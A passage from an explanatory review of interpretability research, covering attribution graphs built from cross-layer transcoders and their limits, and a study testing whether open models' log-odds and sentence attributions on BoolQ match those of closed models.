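where a_s is the activity of s and w(s → t) is the total weight of the direct routes between them. Fixing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes these direct effects linear. The links into a unit therefore add up exactly to its input, and there are no interactions to divide among them. The cost is that the graph cannot explain why attention moved information from one token to another.

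For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one set of paths that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. To test this, the researchers reversed the activity of selected units while running the original model. Reversing the units for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the units for "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the rough size of the sum but did not fully predict the effect of the changes.

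Larger tests also gave mixed results. For pairs of units, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier unit in the original model. When the researchers made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, especially in the sizes of the effects. These results support using a graph to identify possible individual steps to test by intervention more than they support treating it as a complete account.

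The graphs also leave a lot out. In one example, 39 per cent of the influence on the answer came from unexplained error terms. Removing minor nodes makes a graph about ten times smaller but reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then label and group the remaining units largely by hand, and they do not measure how much of the model's behaviour their final diagrams explain. The transcoder can also omit steps that the model takes. On a prompt about capital cities, it replaced a chain of "Copenhagen" units across several layers with units in the first layer.

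Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, with the caution that graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of the grouping and labelling. Other researchers have applied the method to more kinds of model, but its main limits remain. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still fixes the attention patterns. *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies image generators, still needs error terms, and each of its graphs explains one unit at one generation step instead of a whole image.

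### Using an open model to explain a closed one

Replacement models require access to the network's weights, so outsiders cannot build them for closed models. They might instead study an open model and assume the closed one works similarly. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They call the open model a surrogate, although nobody fits it to the closed model's outputs.

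Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts, they calculated a model's log-odds:

ℓ(x) = log P(positive answer) − log P(negative answer).

They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in ℓ as that sentence's attribution. *Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation, r², between two models' log-odds across all prompts. *Attribution fidelity* is r² between their sentence attributions. Both measures, like faithfulness correlation, ignore differences in scale.

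Over all pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Repeated measurements of the same attributions had an r² of at least 0.913, so noise does not account for the gap. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. Two models can therefore give the same answer while depending on different parts of the passage, for example when two sentences each imply "yes" and each model relies on a different one.

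The gap also depends on how the researchers group the prompts:

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Much of the prediction fidelity in the first row comes from both models tending to answer correctly. Suppose each model's log-odds average 2 when the answer is "true" and −2 when it is "false", with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. Even if the two models' deviations from these averages are unrelated, r² is 0.64. An attribution compares two versions of the same prompt, so the difference between "true" and "false" prompts cancels out.

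The last two rows need caution because selecting prompts that both models get right narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. Chlenski and colleagues treat the reversal as a diagnostic. It shows that attribution fidelity can be higher than prediction fidelity, but it does not make prediction fidelity a better guide to a model's reasons. With the correct answer held fixed, the models agree only moderately on both measures.

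Similar internal behaviour is no more reliable as evidence. Across the five open models whose internals the researchers examined, average attention to each sentence was similar, with a median r² of 0.904. Yet attention in an open model explained almost none of the variation in how another model responded to deletions (median r² of 0.002), so the amount of attention a sentence received did not indicate how much it affected the answer. Deleting a sentence also changed the models' final internal states by similar amounts (0.843), but how far those changes pointed towards one answer or the other was much less similar (0.201).

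An open model can still be useful for some prompts. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for counting shared words and 29 per cent for chance. On the other prompts, it was right 47 per cent of the time. Qwen's guesses were no more accurate on prompts where it was more confident.

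These experiments cover only tasks with a few fixed answers and test only the effects of deleting text, so they do not show whether an attribution graph for one model would hold for another. Measuring attribution fidelity also requires deleting sentences from the closed model's prompts, which already gives the auditor that model's own attributions for those prompts. An open model can then reduce the number of queries needed for further prompts or suggest internal mechanisms, but the auditor cannot check those mechanisms from outside. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models' interfaces return no log-probabilities. For such models, an auditor would have to estimate the probabilities by asking each question many times.
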